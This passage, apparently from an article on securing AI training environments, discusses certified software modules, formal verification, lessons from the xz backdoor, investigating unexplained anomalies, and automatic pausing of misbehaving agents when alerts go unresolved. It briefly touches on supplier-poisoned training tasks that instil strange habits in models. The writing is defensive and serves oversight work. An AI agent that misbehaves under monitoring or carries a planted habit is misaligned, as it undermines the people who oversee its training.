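Enyedi proposes that AI agents and human programmers build only from public collections of software modules that people have reviewed and certified, with a record of where each module came from. This could work for the common parts of training environments, such as graders and container set-ups. Mathematical proof of correctness would be stronger than human review, but Enyedi considers it too expensive for most software. The best-known software proved correct this way, the seL4 operating system kernel, has only about 10,000 lines of C. Human certification is cheaper but needs enough careful reviewers, which xz lacked.

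The last proposal is to investigate unexplained anomalies. In the xz case, people accepted the maintainer's explanation for the Valgrind errors. A stricter rule would keep an anomaly under investigation until someone independent of the supplier had reproduced the fault and shown that the supposed fix removed it.

The usual objection is that there are too many alarms. Participants at the US meeting compared the output of security tools to a fire hose and said the tools' makers have an incentive to report too much. The objection is weaker when anyone can reproduce the difference that triggered an alarm. Rajan's method flagged 169 patches, and the first review judged 60 of them, about one in three, to be real faults. Somebody still has to check the rest, and meanwhile the company has to decide whether to stop training. According to Fortune, OpenAI now pauses a model's activity automatically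 if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. That may be enough time to stop a misbehaving agent, but tracing a strange habit back to one supplier's tasks would probably take far longer.
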